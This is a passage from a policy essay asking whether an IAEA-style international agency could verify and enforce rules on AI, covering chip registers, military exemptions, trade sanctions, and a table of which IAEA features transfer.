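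Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, thinks an AI counterpart to the IAEA is unlikely. In Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), he says a comprehensive ban would be practically impossible to verify because leading work may be secret, users are numerous and the technology spreads quickly into other systems. He is right about small systems and private copies, but less convincing about the largest data centres, which analysts already measure from satellite images.

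China sounds friendlier to international institutions. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, asked governments to give equal weight to development and security, and The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) describes China as calling for shared global governance. The reports of these statements don't describe any offer to admit inspectors. WAICO, which promises no unnecessary constraints, is a better guide to what China will accept.

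Belfield would start without China, because hostility between the two powers, China's objections to the American export controls and fears of Chinese espionage make Chinese membership unlikely. The countries that dominate the chip supply, by contrast, are American allies or partners. The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* objects to a similar proposal from Amodei. It argues that if the risks are as large as he describes, governance "cannot stop at the boundary of a single democratic coalition", and that democracies weaken their standing as rule-makers when they write rules without others. It recommends a General Assembly process on verifying advanced AI.

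The objection is sound if the aim is to prevent disasters, since an accident in Shenzhen would affect other countries. But Belfield's coalition would have leverage over the chip supply, which a General Assembly process lacks. Both plans need the United States and currently lack its participation. It rejects global governance and has also pulled back from joint testing with its allies.

Smaller agreements look more promising. The Center on International Cooperation reports that the United States and China reached a narrow deal on AI incidents in 2026. Telling a rival about an accident requires no inspectors and protects both sides, so the deal is little evidence of whether either country would let inspectors into a data centre. It does show that the United States can object to global governance and still make a bilateral agreement.

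### The developers a civilian agency would miss

Critics of a civilian agency can point out that the companies that build the most capable civilian models also supply armed forces. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, February 2026) says that Anthropic's Claude was "extensively deployed" across the department for work such as intelligence analysis. Anthropic had been the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks, and it built custom models for national security customers. The department later moved to drop Anthropic and use rivals' models instead.

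A civilian agency could examine the model that such a company sells to the public, but not the custom versions or anything a defence ministry trained for itself. Worse, governments would have an incentive to reclassify their most ambitious projects as military, and that incentive would grow as the civilian rules became stricter. A body with a plain scope limit would have no right to be told about the change.

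Defenders can reply that the general model is usually built first and costs the most, so an agency that examined it would have seen most of what the army later received. That is true when an army adapts a commercial product, but not when a company never releases its model or a government trains one in secret.

Defenders also say that military powers would never join an agency that covered their armed forces, so a civilian agency is the only kind available. The UN's Dialogue makes this argument less persuasive, because governments left military AI out of it and the United States still stayed away from the launch.

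An AI agency could adapt paragraph 14 of the IAEA's model agreement, under which a state that takes nuclear material for a submarine must report how much it takes. For example, a government that moved 2,000 of its 10,000 registered chips to a defence data centre would declare the number and the date but could keep the work itself secret. Inspectors would then know how many chips had been declared for military use and could track any increase. They would not know what those chips were doing, and the government could still hide some military work on the chips that remained in its civilian data centre.

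### What would happen after a breach

The IAEA refers its hardest cases to the UN Security Council, which has often failed to act. An AI agency that did the same would face a worse version of this problem, because the two leading AI powers both hold vetoes. Rost adds that a state may leave the NPT on 90 days' notice, as North Korea said it was doing, so a government threatened with punishment may simply leave.

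Belfield and Trager both try to avoid the Council by using trade. Under Belfield's plan, exporters would stop selling advanced chips to a country that broke the rules and resume when it complied. Only a few suppliers would need to cooperate. But the plan would work slowly, because the chips already in the country would keep running, and an army with 10,000 of them could still adapt models in minutes. Cutting off supplies would therefore hurt a government trying to train the next leading model far more than one that had misused an existing model.

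The import bans Trager proposes would hurt sooner, and no permanent member could veto them, because each certified country would impose its own. But so many goods now involve AI in their design or manufacture that customs officers would have to check either almost everything or very little. A broad ban would devastate a small economy, but one on China or the United States would also hurt the countries imposing it, and they would probably look for reasons to renew the certificate.

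Penalties are most credible when they are small and the agency controls them. An agency that runs a shared computing pool could suspend one ministry's account within a day, without going to the Security Council. The suspension would end the ministry's access to computing time, but it would not recover any model the army had already copied.

### Which parts transfer

The conclusions below apply to an agency that checks whether the help it provides stays in civilian use. An agency that judged the safety of AI models would also have to answer Rost's argument.

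| IAEA feature | Closest match in AI | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Helps countries use the technology as well as checking them | Training, models and shared computing | Transfers |
| Puts the help, the promise and the right to inspect in one agreement | A contract for each project or computing account | Transfers |
| Examines a plant's design and counts declared items | Building plans, a chip register and random visits | Transfers for chips |
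| Extends the promise to material produced with its help | A clause covering adapted copies and models trained on a donated model's outputs | Transfers on paper, but is much harder to check |
| Seals containers and watches them with cameras | Tamper-evident chips, but no way to show that nobody copied the weights | Needs change for chips, no counterpart for weights |
| Sets a significant quantity below which a bomb is unlikely | A computing threshold works only for large training jobs | No counterpart for military use |
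| Finds traces of past work with environmental samples | Job logs and comparisons of weights, which depend on what the state hands over | No close counterpart |
| Seeks access to undeclared places | Visits prompted by satellite pictures, power use or whistleblowers | Needs change, and would miss small sites |
| Records how much material leaves for a permitted military use | Declarations of chips that move to military sites | Needs change, but workable |
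| Rests mainly on a treaty in which most states give up one military use, nuclear weapons | Amodei's proposed ban on using AI for biological weapons | No counterpart in force |
| Leaves the strongest powers' weapons programmes alone | Exempting the United States and China | Tolerable for limiting the spread of AI, but not for controlling its leading developers |
| Reports breaches to the Security Council | The same route | Transfers, with the vetoes |
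| Can withdraw its help | Closed accounts and an end to chip sales | Needs change, because copied models remain |
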